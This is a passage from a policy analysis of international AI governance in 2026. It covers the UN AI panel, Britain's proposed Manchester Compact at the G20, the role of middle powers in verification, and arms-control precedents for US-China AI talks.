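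The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The dialogue is open to every UN member, which would make it more representative than earlier efforts. Business Standard's *An AI compact* (2025) cites a UN finding that seven countries take part in all the major AI governance initiatives and more than 100 take part in none. But the dialogue covers only civilian AI, and the Assembly cannot impose limits on its members. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

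The scientific panel may do more to encourage restraint than the larger dialogue. A panel with both Chinese and American scientists could narrow their governments' disagreement about the danger, but only if officials in both capitals believed its findings.

### Britain's proposed compact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. In September he presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries should "draw a line in the sand" to keep humans in control.

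Burnham's argument rests on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute is highly uncertain but believes that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It finds no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The proposed Manchester Compact does not yet have a treaty text. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives four principles for it:

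- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third principles would help with the incident channel and verification. The first could become a real limit if governments had to stop any model whose developer could not show that people can control it. Burnham has not proposed such a rule, and without one a government could endorse all four principles and let its companies continue as before.

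The compact has more sympathisers than committed supporters. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, called for a similar global compact at the 2025 G20 summit, with human oversight and safety built into AI systems (The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*). On 4 December, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia attended the London launch of ten principles for responsible AI, which also call for human control (Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). King Charles convened that separate initiative, and attending the launch did not commit anyone to Burnham's plan.

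Britain's position at the G20 is weak. The United States has asked the group not to govern AI, and G20 declarations require consensus and have no legal force. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico report, says that Burnham will need American and Chinese approval and will probably begin with private talks rather than a major push at the Miami summit in December. The leaders' summit in Manchester is not until 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham says the world cannot wait that long to act.

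Britain also asks for more than its own law requires. It plans to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain could make independent checks compulsory at home first, which would give other governments a working example.

### What middle powers could contribute

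Countries outside the two AI powers cannot force either to slow down, but they have expertise and equipment that an agreement would need. Burnham, for example, has offered other governments help from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make chipmaking machines, materials or memory that are hard to replace. Their companies' records could help inspectors count chips, and their governments could refuse to supply a country that broke an agreement.

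Capri wants middle powers to develop shared evaluation methods and common rules. He suggests CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one possible model. Its members pool money and share equipment under a treaty. A similar laboratory could test American and Chinese AI systems if both governments trusted its staff. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened the first legally binding international convention on AI for signature. Countries can therefore agree on binding rules without China, but this convention does not cover national security activities, so it does little about an arms race.

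Most of these countries depend on American technology and many on American protection, which makes it harder for them to press Washington or appear neutral to Beijing. Britain announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in September, the same month it offered to be an honest broker (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). Singapore or Switzerland might be a more acceptable host for inspectors. Britain could still design the tests, if it published them and let Chinese researchers check them.

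### How talks could turn into limits

Agreements to communicate and agreements to limit weapons have sometimes developed together. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. By then they had been negotiating limits on missile launchers for two years, and they signed the first ones eight months later. Washington and Beijing are not negotiating limits alongside their AI talks.

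A closer precedent is the promise that Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. They also set up regular talks and a hotline. The United States had been preparing sanctions, so China had a reason to agree. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, though the decline had begun before the deal, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Beijing can evidently accept a restriction when it faces sanctions for refusing, but the hotline did not make this one last.

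Several steps would show that the AI talks were becoming more serious:

| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Both governments publish the same commitment on military AI | Only American officials have described one |
| They define an incident and name the staff who will run the channel | Nothing published |
| They test the same models and compare results | Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods |
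| Each makes its developers observe a limit on condition that the other does the same | No public offer from either government |

Only the last step would slow anyone down. Washington could offer, for example, to impose the 60-day wait from Amodei's plan if Beijing did the same. If Beijing refused, supporters of primacy would have better evidence for their view. If it accepted, the two governments would need far more than an incident channel to check that the other was complying.

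Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A written commitment on military AI would be the easiest place to start, since both governments already say that people should stay in control.
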